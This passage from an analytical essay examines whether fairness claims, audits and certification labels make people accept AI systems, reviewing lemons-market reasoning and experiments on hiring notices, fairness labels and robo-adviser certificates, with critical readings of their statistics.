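These examples suggest that a fairness signal is informative when it costs unfair firms sufficiently more than fair ones, when an outsider checks it, when firms face penalties for false claims, and when the audience can understand it. The last three conditions matter largely because they create or preserve the difference in cost.

Outside checking makes it harder for an unfair firm to invent a good result, but only if the checker has a reason to be accurate. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment there. Auditors under the usual system regularly reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true figures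 were typically higher. When the researchers changed the arrangements to reward accuracy, auditors reported more truthfully and plants polluted less. AI auditors could face the same conflict of interest, although a second inspector can check a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about fairness.

A penalty can make even a cheap statement informative. Suppose an unfair firm that publishes the statement, at a cost of 0.1, has a 40% chance of paying a fine of 10. Its expected cost is then 4.1, which is more than acceptance is worth, so it stays silent. If the chance of a fine is only 20%, the expected cost is 2.1 and the firm still lies. This example doesn't establish whether real penalties are large and likely enough to deter lying.

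Guarantees, which Akerlof mentions as one remedy for the lemons problem, work in a similar way. An employer could promise £500 to every applicant whose rejection an independent reviewer overturns. The promise would cost £2,500 a year if the reviewer overturned five rejections and £250,000 if the reviewer overturned 500.

Finally, the audience has to be able to tell a strict test from a loose one. Suppose equal numbers of firms take each test and the certificates look the same. About 61% of certified firms are then fair, and the audience has to treat them all alike. Firms that took the loose test therefore get some of the credit that firms that took the strict one deserve. This leaves firms with little reason to pay for the strict test and recreates the lemons problem in the market for audits.

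### Where the model fits AI badly

A system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, although the examples divide firms into fair and unfair. The earlier hiring tool, for instance, passed the four-fifths rule but failed equal opportunity. Spence notes that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability and not another. Similarly, an audit might reliably identify firms with good impact ratios but provide no information about how those firms treat qualified applicants.

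Akerlof's sellers know which cars are lemons, but a firm may not know whether its own system is fair, especially when it can't tell which rejected applicants were qualified. A firm that wrongly believes its system is fair will publish a statement in good faith, and the threat of a fine won't deter it. It may also commission the demanding audit, expecting to spend 1, and then discover that the repairs will cost 5. If it can then quietly drop the audit, the public will never learn the result.

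Spence's employer eventually sees how productive new workers are and can correct a mistaken belief about education. Applicants get much less feedback. A woman rejected by the tool usually doesn't know whether it would have selected an equally qualified man, so a misleading signal could last for years. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that most evaluations test a model before release instead of following what happens to people afterwards. A firm could honestly pass such a test and become unfair later, when different people start applying.

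The model also assumes that acceptance is worth paying for. Unlike Akerlof's buyers, many people affected by AI cannot walk away. If an employer will receive plenty of applications whatever it does, acceptance by applicants might be worth only 0.5 to it. Even a fair employer would then not spend 1 on the audit, and the public would be wrong to take the missing audit as a sign of unfairness.

### A market experiment with AI

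*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose between AI systems of uncertain quality. The researchers recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called "lemons", 15%. The ten systems were refreshed after every decision so that participants couldn't find a good one and stick with it.

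Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants received no information about quality. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. A final group, which faced nine lemons, also saw a rating of each system's training data and could use it to identify the one good system with certainty. This group had 30 participants, and the other six had 50 each.

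The researchers assumed that participants answering for themselves would be right 55% of the time and earn an average of 16.5 coins per decision. The accuracy rates imply the following average earnings from delegating:

| Lemons among the ten | System picked at random | System with a high accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 coins | 24.2 coins |
| 6 | 13.5 coins | 19.5 coins |
| 9 | 6.8 coins | 10.1 coins |

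Someone who wanted to maximise her earnings would therefore always delegate when there were three lemons. With six, she would delegate only if she could see the labels. With nine, she would delegate only if she also had the data rating, and she would then average 27 coins.

Participants delegated less when there were more lemons, as predicted, but they didn't adjust nearly enough. Across the groups with no information or only accuracy labels, they delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. Participants without labels learned little from experience. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

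The accuracy labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, though the researchers had expected them to. They did help people choose better systems. Over ten decisions, participants with labels earned about 36 more coins when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins, which could have been due to chance.

Erlei and colleagues say that participants with labels chose lemons about as rarely as possible when there were three, but 15 percentage points too often when there were six and 55 points too often when there were nine. The last figure seems too high. With nine lemons, three of the four systems with a high label were lemons, so even someone who always followed the labels would have picked a lemon 75% of the time, and adding 55 points to that would exceed 100%. Participants may have used the labels better than the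 researchers suggest, and their main mistake with nine lemons was to delegate at all.

The full-information result is the most relevant to acceptance. Participants could see which system was 90% accurate, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. On average, they each earned 147 coins less than if they had always delegated, a loss of nearly a fifth. The researchers suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment can't show which. A firm could therefore prove that its system was good and still fail to persuade many people to use it.

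The experiment did not test fairness, which Erlei and colleagues say is harder to measure and communicate than accuracy. Participants also had unusually good conditions for interpreting a signal. The labels were truthful, and participants knew that a third of lemons had a high label. A job applicant reading a bias audit is unlikely to know what share of unfair systems would pass it.

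## Does saying that a system is fair make people accept it?

Several groups of researchers have tested how people respond to claims that a system is fair. Some claims made participants rate the system as fairer, even though applicants have little reason to believe a claim that any employer could easily make. Other claims had no clear effect, and one made participants rate the system as less fair. There is less evidence that an employer's claims raise trust in the employer or persuade more people to apply.

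### Four versions of a hiring notice

Morse and colleagues tested four notices, including the "blind" one quoted earlier, on US workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks. All four notices said that the company partly automated its screening with algorithms it had designed to be inclusive and fair. The control group read nothing more. A second group also read the claim of blindness. The third group's notice described demographic parity, saying that the algorithms continually check for disparities to ensure equal outcomes, so that black and white applicants have similar chances of an interview. The fourth group's notice described equal opportunity by making the same promise only for qualified applicants.

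Participants then answered questions on five-point scales. Their average answers were:

| Notice | Procedural fairness | Trust in the employer | Employer's attractiveness | Interest in applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.35 | 3.25 | 3.34 | 2.86 |
| Blind | 3.57 | 3.30 | 3.40 | 2.97 |
| Demographic parity | 3.31 | 3.14 | 3.19 | 2.76 |
| Equal opportunity | 3.39 | 3.25 | 3.32 | 2.81 |

The blind notice raised ratings of procedural fairness by 0.22 points compared with the control. That is about 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect by a common convention. If you picked one reader of each notice at random, the reader of the blind notice would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. The blind notice had no statistically significant effect on trust or attractiveness, and its effect on interest in applying fell just short of significance (p = 0.075).

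Morse and colleagues report that the equal-opportunity notice made the algorithms seem less fair than the control notice did. In the table, however, the average for the equal-opportunity notice is slightly higher than for the control notice (3.39 versus 3.35). The results probably differ because their statistical model compares each notice with the average of all four groups, which the blind notice raises, and adjusts for participants' backgrounds and views. It seems safer to conclude that the equal-opportunity notice made no clear difference.

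Readers also didn't reliably notice what the two group-based notices promised. When asked how far the algorithms would ensure equal outcomes, the demographic-parity group averaged 3.68 and the control group 3.45. On a similar question about equal opportunities for qualified applicants, the averages were 3.85 and 3.64. Both differences could be due to chance. But the blind group understood much better than the control group that the algorithms ignored demographic characteristics (3.93 against 2.74).

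The control notice may be part of the reason, because it had already promised fair and inclusive recruiting. Its readers could reasonably have assumed that the algorithms produced equal outcomes. The experiment therefore tests what a specific explanation adds to a general promise of fairness. An employer deciding whether to mention fairness at all would need to know how people respond to a notice without that promise.

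There are also reasons to be cautious about the paper's results. It reports 575 participants, but its main tables cover 557. The researchers analysed men separately from women and non-binary participants, and found that the blind notice improved fairness ratings only in the second group. A significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of men. One table implies that men made up 53% of the sample, while another lists 259 men and 296 other participants. If someone swapped the labels, the notice improved ratings among men instead.

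### Why the correlation with trust proves little

Participants who thought the procedure was fair also tended to trust the employer. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This alone doesn't show that a company could win trust by making its AI look fairer.

People who rated procedural fairness one point higher also rated trust about 0.87 points higher on average, as estimated from the correlation and the spread of the answers. In the experiment, the blind notice raised fairness ratings by 0.22 points. If perceived fairness caused all of the difference in trust, the notice should also have raised trust by about 0.19 points, but it raised trust by 0.05.

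The correlation between fairness and trust could be high even if no notice made anyone trust the company more. Suppose Maria thinks well of most companies and gives this one 4 for both fairness and trust, while Tom is suspicious of them all and gives it 2 for both. A sample of people like them would produce a very high correlation. A notice might persuade Tom that the software ignores race and raise his fairness rating to 2.5, but he could still distrust the company as much as before.

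Participants' general views on AI explain only part of the correlation between fairness and trust. People with more positive views gave higher ratings for both fairness (a correlation of 0.58) and trust (0.66), but statistically controlling for those views only reduces the correlation between fairness and trust from 0.79 to about 0.67. Some of the rest may come from participants' mood, their attitude to business or a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Trust could also influence perceived fairness, because someone who likes the sound of an employer may assume that it treats applicants well.

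However, the experiment is too small to show whether the blind notice increases trust. The margin of error for the difference in trust is about 0.19 points, so the true effect of the notice could be anything from a small loss to a gain of 0.24, a range that includes the predicted 0.19. To detect an effect of that size reliably, the researchers would have needed about 290 readers for each notice, roughly twice as many as they had. The results therefore don't rule out that fairness signals build trust, but the correlation isn't good evidence that they do.

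Morse and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found that the blind notice increased perceived fairness, and that perceived fairness predicted greater trust, attractiveness and interest in applying. Participants were randomly assigned to read different notices, which supports the first link, but the second depends on correlations because perceived fairness was not randomly assigned. People who had read the blind notice also seemed to trust the employer slightly less than others who thought the procedure equally fair (p = 0.066). The notice may have raised fairness ratings without creating the goodwill that usually accompanies them.

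### Claims that fail or backfire

Communication researchers Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler found that a claim of fairness can make matters worse. They had nearly 250 people complete an online job application, then told them whether they had got the role and whether the decision came from a hiring manager, an algorithm, or a manager using an algorithm. Some also read that this decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased.

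The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025) reports that the claim of fairness helped the manager, with or without the algorithm's assistance. When the algorithm decided alone, perceived fairness was lower among people who read the claim than among those who did not. Piercy calls this a boomerang effect, in which an attempt at persuasion pushes people in the opposite direction. He thinks that many people accept algorithmic decision-making up to a point but believe that only a human could properly understand them.

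In its account, the university says that perceptions of fairness "plummeted" but gives no averages, so the effect is hard to compare with others. The experiment was also fairly small, with around 40 people for each combination of decision-maker and claim if the groups were about equal. Experiments of that size tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

The wording may also have contributed, because it combined a claim about bias with a claim about experience. A manager who has made 1,000 hiring decisions has probably spent years doing it, but software can make that many in a morning, so the same number might make an algorithm look barely tested. A cleaner experiment would call each decision-maker unbiased without mentioning how many decisions it has made.

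Participants did respond well when they received a reason for the decision, such as lacking a qualification other applicants had. Piercy concludes that companies are probably better off saying little about their use of AI in hiring, "whether or not that is the just thing to do". New York City's notice requirement limits how far employers there can follow this advice.

Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023), in *&lt;/Click to begin your digital interview&gt;*, found no clear effect in either direction. In the second of two experiments, 302 people in the UK recorded video answers to three job interview questions. They believed a large company wanted feedback on its selection process and that they should behave as if they were applying. The researchers told some participants that a manager would evaluate the recording and others that an algorithm would. About half also read that the company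 had chosen this evaluator because it "prevents biases and prejudices and allows to make objective decisions".

This sentence raised perceived fairness by only 0.07 on a five-point scale and left the employer's attractiveness unchanged. Having an algorithm instead of a manager lowered perceived fairness by 0.53, more than seven times as much. Participants did take in the sentence, since those who read it agreed more strongly that the company used the process to prevent bias and make objective decisions (3.75 against 3.44), but they didn't rate the process as noticeably fairer.

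This result contradicts the other two less than it appears to. The 0.07 estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the true effect could be as large as the blind notice's 0.22. The estimate also averages over people evaluated by a human and people evaluated by an algorithm. If the sentence helped the manager and hurt the algorithm, as Piercy and Baumler found, the two effects could largely cancel out.

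A claim about bias may also fail to address what bothers applicants. *Algorithms in personnel selection, applicants' attributions about organizations' intents and organizational attractiveness* (Koch-Bayram and Kaibel, 2023) reports experiments with 259 and 342 participants on what people infer about an employer from its screening methods. Participants were more likely to think that the employer wanted to cut costs and exploit applicants when an algorithm did the screening, and more likely to think that it wanted good staff and cared about applicants' well-being when a human expert did. They found the employer much less attractive when it used an algorithm, and these inferences explained part of the effect.

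Their second experiment avoids some of the problems with the 0.79 correlation. The researchers randomly varied who did the screening, and also randomly encouraged participants to attribute particular motives to the employer. This let them test whether beliefs about motives affect the employer's attractiveness, not only whether the two are correlated.

An applicant might therefore accept that the software is unbiased and still resent a company that won't spend ten minutes reading her CV. Koch-Bayram and Kaibel advise employers to explain why they use algorithms, but the employer in the interview experiment said it wanted to prevent bias and gained little from saying so. A different reason might work better, such as being able to reply to every applicant within a week.

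### Experiments that found gains

*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) reports an experiment in which people's choices affected their pay. The study had 744 people in the US play workers. Each completed a reasoning test, a counting test and a "job task" that combined the two. Workers decided whether an algorithm or another participant playing a manager would choose between them and a rival, using both people's test results. They could earn an extra 50 pence if they got the job.

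In the baseline group, 47% of workers chose the algorithm, compared with 59% in a group that knew the algorithm ignored gender. This 12 percentage point difference is among the clearest evidence that a fairness feature can change behaviour. But the baseline group had read that both the manager and the algorithm would take gender into account. The experiment therefore shows the effect of telling people that an algorithm no longer uses gender. The effect may be different when an employer that never mentioned gender announces that its algorithm ignores it.

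A third group learned exactly how the algorithm worked. It predicted a worker's result on the job task from this equation:

Job task = 0.33 × reasoning + 0.39 × counting − 0.35 (if male) + 2.6

The algorithm would predict a result of 6.92 for a woman who scored 6 on both tests and 6.57 for a man with the same scores. It predicted lower results for men because women in the training data did better on the job task than men with similar test results. Showing workers the equation did not make them more likely to choose the algorithm. It also revealed that the algorithm favoured women, which gave men a reason to avoid it.

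*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Debiasing on Applicant Quality* (Awad, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, on decisions to apply for competitive jobs. A representative sample of 1,002 Americans faced a human evaluator, an AI, or a version of either that the researchers had "debiased". Using AI instead of a human did not change the gender diversity of the applicants. Debiasing either evaluator increased it without reducing the number of strong applicants. Unlike Piercy and Baumler's participants, people here did not reject the idea of an unbiased algorithm.

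Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) found in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* that hiding applicants' gender from evaluators had no effect on whether people applied. Participants prepared a written application and decided whether to submit it to a human, to ChatGPT, or to one of two combinations in which one advised the other. The researchers randomly varied whether evaluators would learn the participants' gender. Compared with evaluation by a human alone, evaluation by AI alone reduced application rates by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 points among men.

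Irlenbusch and colleagues point out that everyone in the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues was already a candidate for the job. Those workers chose only who would judge them, and someone can prefer a blind algorithm to a manager without being any more willing to apply. People may also decide not to apply for reasons that have little to do with bias. In the 2026 experiment, women who had avoided competition in an earlier task received the best evaluations from the AI but applied least often. They underestimated their chances, and telling them that the AI was fair would not necessarily have corrected that.

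A favourable comparison with human recruiters seems to make people more willing to accept a hiring algorithm. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,382 people in total. When the researchers told participants that an algorithm led to the hiring of more women or racial minorities than human recruiters did, participants considered it more capable, better intentioned and more honest, and were more willing to adopt it and follow its recommendations. The effects reversed when the researchers said that the algorithm led to fewer such hires.

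The demographic-parity notice also described results for different groups, but it did not increase acceptance, possibly because "similar rates of selection" is harder to understand than "more women than human recruiters hire" and doesn't compare the tool with the alternative. The audiences also differed. Employers decide whether to adopt a tool and follow its recommendations, while an applicant might care less about the company's diversity figures than about her own prospects.

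### Acceptance after a decision

In most of these experiments, participants gave their opinions before they knew how the system had judged them, whereas affected people often form theirs afterwards. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) compared the effect of bias against groups with the effect of personally receiving a favorable or unfavorable decision.

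The researchers analysed 579 responses from workers on Mechanical Turk. The participants read about an algorithm that would supposedly decide who received a "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to tasks that often pay better. Some saw a table in which the algorithm's error rates were almost the same for every group, between 6.2% and 6.5%. Others saw large differences, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The researchers then told each participant that the algorithm had passed or failed them. They chose the result at random and explained this at the end.

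Failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. The researchers' model predicts these ratings for people who had expected to pass:

| Personal result | Similar error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

People who passed under the biased algorithm rated it as fairer than people who failed under the unbiased algorithm rated theirs. Disappointed expectations don't fully explain this, because failing also lowered the ratings of people who had expected to fail. The most educated participants' ratings barely depended on their own result.

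This is a problem for organisations that survey affected people about whether a system is fair. Suppose one employer has a biased tool that accepts half of its applicants and another has an unbiased tool that accepts a tenth. If applicants reacted as in the table, both would receive an average rating of about 4.0. The first employer could then improve its rating by accepting more people, without reducing the bias. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring this "outcome favorability" effect whenever an organisation judges fairness from users' feedback.

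Rejection also limits what an employer can expect from a notice, because an employer with 1,000 applicants for ten jobs will disappoint 990 of them. Failing lowered ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations, while the blind notice raised them by about 0.3 among people who had not yet been rejected. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and settings. Nobody in either experiment both read a blind notice and received a rejection, so it isn't clear whether such a notice would make rejection easier to accept or make the rejected applicant more cynical.

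The 0.40 effect of bias may also depend on the error rates used. The researchers tested only one set of unequal rates, and a more extreme set might have had a larger effect. They also didn't say whether the errors helped or harmed each group. A woman who reads that the algorithm is wrong about 10.7% of women can't tell whether it mostly rejects good workers or approves bad ones.

Wang and colleagues also varied what participants read about how the algorithm was built and used. On average, it made no significant difference whether the organisation published details of the algorithm, whether staff reviewed its decisions, or who had built it, and together these descriptions explained less than 1% of the variation in perceived fairness. Companies often advertise staff review and published details as evidence of responsible AI, so this result should worry them, although the researchers suspect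 that some participants didn't believe the descriptions or didn't understand why they mattered.

Some of the descriptions did change how people reacted to bias. One comparison involved an algorithm that used hand-written rules, decided without human review and came with no public information. Among people who passed, unequal error rates lowered its rating by 1.07 points if an outside company had built it, but by only 0.10 if the organisation's own computer scientists had. Participants may have assumed that in-house scientists had good reasons for the differences and that a contractor did not. Publishing details about the algorithm made the effect of bias about half a point worse, perhaps because openness leads people to expect better results.

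### What could explain the differences

The claims in these experiments differ in how specific they are. The blind notice described something the software does, while Piercy and Baumler's participants read a general verdict that the algorithm was unbiased. People may find a description more believable than self-praise. But being specific is not enough, because readers didn't respond to the demographic-parity and equal-opportunity notices, which were also specific. A claim may also need to be easy to grasp, and blindness is, even though it is a weak safeguard. This explanation remains untested, because Morse and colleagues compared several specific claims with one another but not with a plain statement that the algorithms were unbiased.

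Piercy and Baumler used the same words to make the claim about a manager and an algorithm and got opposite results, which suggests that people have different suspicions about each. In *Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management*, Moritz and Wehner (2026) report that people associated discrimination by algorithms with biased data and opacity, and discrimination by humans with favouritism. A long record of unbiased decisions could reassure an applicant that a manager doesn't have favourites, but it reveals less about the data an algorithm learned from, and it might remind her of a problem she hadn't been thinking about. It is hard to generalise, though, because debiasing helped both kinds of evaluator in the experiment by Awad and colleagues.

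Prior suspicion might also explain why people react differently to the same claim. In the study of hiring notices, general views on AI predicted trust in the employer about ten times as strongly as the blind notice did (standardised coefficients of 0.67 and 0.06). Morse and colleagues suggest that people with negative views of AI, or no views, may respond less to fairness claims. That is plausible, but their analysis only adjusts for these views and doesn't test whether the notice affected enthusiasts and sceptics differently.

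Koch-Bayram and colleagues tested the effect of experiencing discrimination more directly. In their first experiment, with 209 US job-seekers, using an algorithm as the evaluator lowered perceived fairness by 0.65 points among people who reported little discrimination at work, and made no difference among those who reported a lot. In the second experiment, perceived fairness fell by 0.78 points in the first group and by 0.24 in the second, though the smaller fall could be due to chance. Someone who has lost jobs because of a prejudiced manager may well see software as an improvement.

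The sentence about preventing bias, however, did not work significantly better on people who had experienced discrimination (p = 0.38). The researchers expected it to, because those people have the most reason to care. Past discrimination therefore seems to affect how people feel about algorithms more than how they respond to an employer's claims about them. The participants were a general online sample. A larger study could still find a modest difference.

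Nobody has isolated the effect of stakes. Readers of the four notices imagined a job, Wang and colleagues' participants thought they might gain or lose a real qualification, and the workers who chose between a manager and an algorithm could earn 50 pence. People might examine a claim more carefully when more depends on it, or they might have so few alternatives that they apply regardless of what the notice says. To find out, researchers would have to vary the stakes while keeping the claim the same.

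The effect of promising fairness is also hard to separate from the effect of disclosing that AI is used. In *Overcoming Negative Perceptions of Algorithmic IT Hiring Through Fairness and Transparency Disclosures*, Thepsouvan, Erskine and Greer (2024) used a design that can separate the two. They showed 200 people one of three advertisements for the same IT job: one that didn't mention algorithms, one that did, and one that added a commitment to fairness and transparency. In the initial results, interest in applying varied significantly with the level of detail, which doesn't by itself establish that the commitment helped. An employer would want to know whether the third advertisement did better than the second, and whether it made up for any applicants lost by mentioning algorithms.

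Who makes the claim may matter most. Dargnies and colleagues had nothing to sell, and they programmed their own algorithm so that they could give participants complete and truthful information. Their participants got a fact from a fairly neutral source. Piercy and Baumler's participants read praise for the algorithm that had just accepted or rejected them, and applicants in the interview experiment heard from a company defending its own choice. None of these experiments compared the same claim from an employer and from a neutral source, but in a job advertisement the claim comes only from the employer.

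## Do audits and certificates persuade people where a company's own word does not?

When an outside body vouches for an AI system, people no longer have to rely only on the company that profits from it. In some experiments, a certification label (a mark showing that a system has met a stated standard) raised trust considerably, while in others it made almost no difference. Most of the labels were for "trustworthy AI" in general rather than fairness, and none of the researchers compared a company's claim with the same claim from an outside body.

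Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

### Labels that raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the national population in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100 for trust and willingness to use the system. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss non-profit foundation had developed for digital services in general. After answering some questions about the label, participants were told that both systems had received it and rated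 them again.

| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four averages rose, but the survey had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without hearing about a label. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said it would. Those who said yes may then have raised their scores to be consistent, which could explain part of the nine-point increase in high-stakes trust.

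Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have a stronger effect when the stakes are high. However, ratings of the high-stakes systems started lower and had more room to rise. The label closed about 18% of the gap between the average trust rating and 100 for high-stakes systems, and about 20% for low-stakes systems. People trusted high-stakes systems with a label less than low-stakes systems without one.

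de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used separate groups. Their largest experiment had 846 participants, recruited to represent the UK population by gender, age and ethnicity. Some read about MyJob, an imaginary AI system that decides which job applicants get an interview, and others about an AI that recommends music. Half of the participants learned that the system had a label for trustworthy AI. They read that a specialist foundation had awarded it after experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission advisory group. The other half read that the system had not received a label.

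On seven-point scales, people rated the labelled systems more competent (5.06 against 4.27) and were more inclined to use them (4.04 against 3.40). The label's effect did not vary significantly with the stakes, which fits the Swiss results once the different starting points are taken into account.

The label had its largest effect on a scale of goodwill and integrity, which included statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". Scores averaged 4.69 with the label and 3.75 without it. Experts who check software against a list of criteria don't assess whether it cares about users, so participants may have formed a better general opinion of the system without thinking about what the label covered.

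The same researchers ran two smaller experiments on MyJob, with 128 and 232 people they had recruited through social media and direct messages. The same simple label raised ratings of competence by 0.95 points in one experiment and 2.06 in the other. A more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, raised them by 2.63 points. There is no obvious reason why the simple label's effect would be twice as large in one experiment as in the other, and the UK experiment is probably a better guide to its effect on the public.

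### Labels that made little difference

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group had a human adviser. The other three had an AI called FinBot, with different information about its quality:

- One group learned nothing about any checks on FinBot.
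- Another read that the TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, had certified that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes.
- The third read that computer-checked mathematical proofs guaranteed that FinBot delivered the results it was supposed to.

A proof of this kind can offer more than a test, which covers only the cases that someone thought to try. It could show, for example, that FinBot will never recommend a risky portfolio to any cautious client, whatever else the client enters. If people responded to the strength of the evidence, the proof should have impressed them most.

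| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three versions of FinBot. The margin of error on the certificate's effect on trust is about 0.2 points, so the certificate is unlikely to have raised trust by more than about 0.1. The effect on investment is less certain because the amounts varied so much from person to person. The certificate could have reduced the average investment by about €5,000 or increased it by about €10,000.

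The assurances did make people feel better informed. Participants' average rating of how well they understood what the adviser does and its limits rose from 2.95 with no information to 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the assurance of a proof. Only the difference between the proof and no information was clearly significant. Participants did not see a proof, and few could have followed one.

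*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) also found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Trust did increase among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may not show that respected certifiers build trust, because someone who already trusts official bodies may simply be a trusting person, as with Maria and Tom in the earlier example. Participants also said they wanted verification of AI systems more than any other assurance, although they understood verification seals the least.

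Magdalena Wischnewski worked on both studies, so they are not entirely independent of each other.

### Why the results conflict

Three of these experiments are easy to compare, and they differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Who saw the label | What the comparison group learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Everyone, after rating the systems without it | No comparison group | Ratings rose by 5 to 9 points out of 100 |
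| de Almeida and colleagues, UK experiment | Half of the participants | The system had no label | Ratings were 0.6 to 0.9 points higher out of 7 |
| Tausch and colleagues | One group of four | Nothing about quality checks | No clear difference |

Seeing a system both with and without a label probably made the Swiss participants pay more attention to the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because de Almeida and colleagues compared separate groups and still found large gains.

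The "trust tipping point" that Wischnewski and colleagues suggest doesn't explain the conflict well either. This idea, from earlier research, is that a label helps only when trust is fairly low to begin with. Without a label, FinBot scored 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the UK systems scored 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, both about 54% of the way up. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but FinBot doesn't seem to have started with much more trust. The low-stakes systems in Switzerland started higher than either and still gained trust with a label.

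Part of the 0.79-point difference in perceived competence in the UK experiment may be a penalty for the unlabelled system. People in the comparison group first read that some AI systems have a label for trustworthy AI, and then that this one had not received it. That could have lowered their opinion of the system even if they had never thought about such labels before. However, the comparison groups in the two smaller experiments saw no label and were not told one was missing, and those experiments also found gains.

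The text that came with the label seems a likelier explanation. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI, then asked how trustworthy it was, so some participants may only have been repeating what they had read. Tausch and colleagues described the TÜV certificate and immediately added that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This accurate caution may have cancelled out the reassurance.

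If so, a certificate that states its limits would persuade fewer people than one that doesn't, and companies that want to win acceptance would have a reason to choose the less candid certifier. An experiment could easily test this by comparing the same label with and without a caution, but none of these did.

### What people assume about unlabelled systems

Whether a company can safely avoid an audit depends on what people make of a missing label.

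In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people in Germany and Austria rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label (green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate, red for low), and others had none. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all increased with the level on the label. Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with yellow labels.

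A manufacturer whose fridge would get a red label therefore does better to leave it unlabelled, because buyers will treat it as average. A manufacturer expecting yellow gains nothing by applying. If only green products carry labels, the unlabelled ones are worse than average, but people who judge them as yellow overlook this. In this experiment, people didn't penalise companies for leaving products unlabelled.

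People seem to react more harshly when someone points out that the label is missing. De Almeida and colleagues had each participant in the UK rate two systems. One group saw a labelled system followed by an unlabelled one, while the comparison group saw two unlabelled systems. The first group rated the unlabelled system less competent (3.92 against 4.21) and were less inclined to use it (3.03 against 3.32). The label therefore helped one company partly by hurting others. If half of the systems in a market had labels and these effects held, the average intention to use AI would rise by less than 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and a small firm with a fair system but no money for an audit would lose out.

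This result is harder to interpret because the researchers found no sign that the order of the two systems mattered. They randomised the order, and their description suggests that half of the participants rated the unlabelled system first. Those people couldn't have been comparing it with a labelled system they hadn't yet seen, so if the comparison caused the lower ratings, we would expect order to matter.

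Pfeuffer's experiment also comes closest to comparing a label with a company's own words. Half of the products appeared with an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." The slogans had no effect on trust, with or without a label. But they didn't claim that the product was trustworthy or fair, and a statement that did might have increased trust.

Participants responded to the colours without knowing how good a product had to be to earn green. Pfeuffer explained the seven criteria behind the label but deliberately set no thresholds, and assigned the labels to products at random. This design isolates the label's effect on people, and the result also suggests that a label with low standards could easily mislead them.

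The labels made more difference to participants with higher general trust in AI, who rated green products higher and red products lower. People who knew more about AI showed the same pattern. Morse and colleagues had suspected that sceptics would respond less to fairness claims, and this exploratory result supports them, at least for labels. A company's certificate may therefore mostly impress people who are already comfortable with AI, even if the company hopes to win over sceptics.

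### After people have used the system

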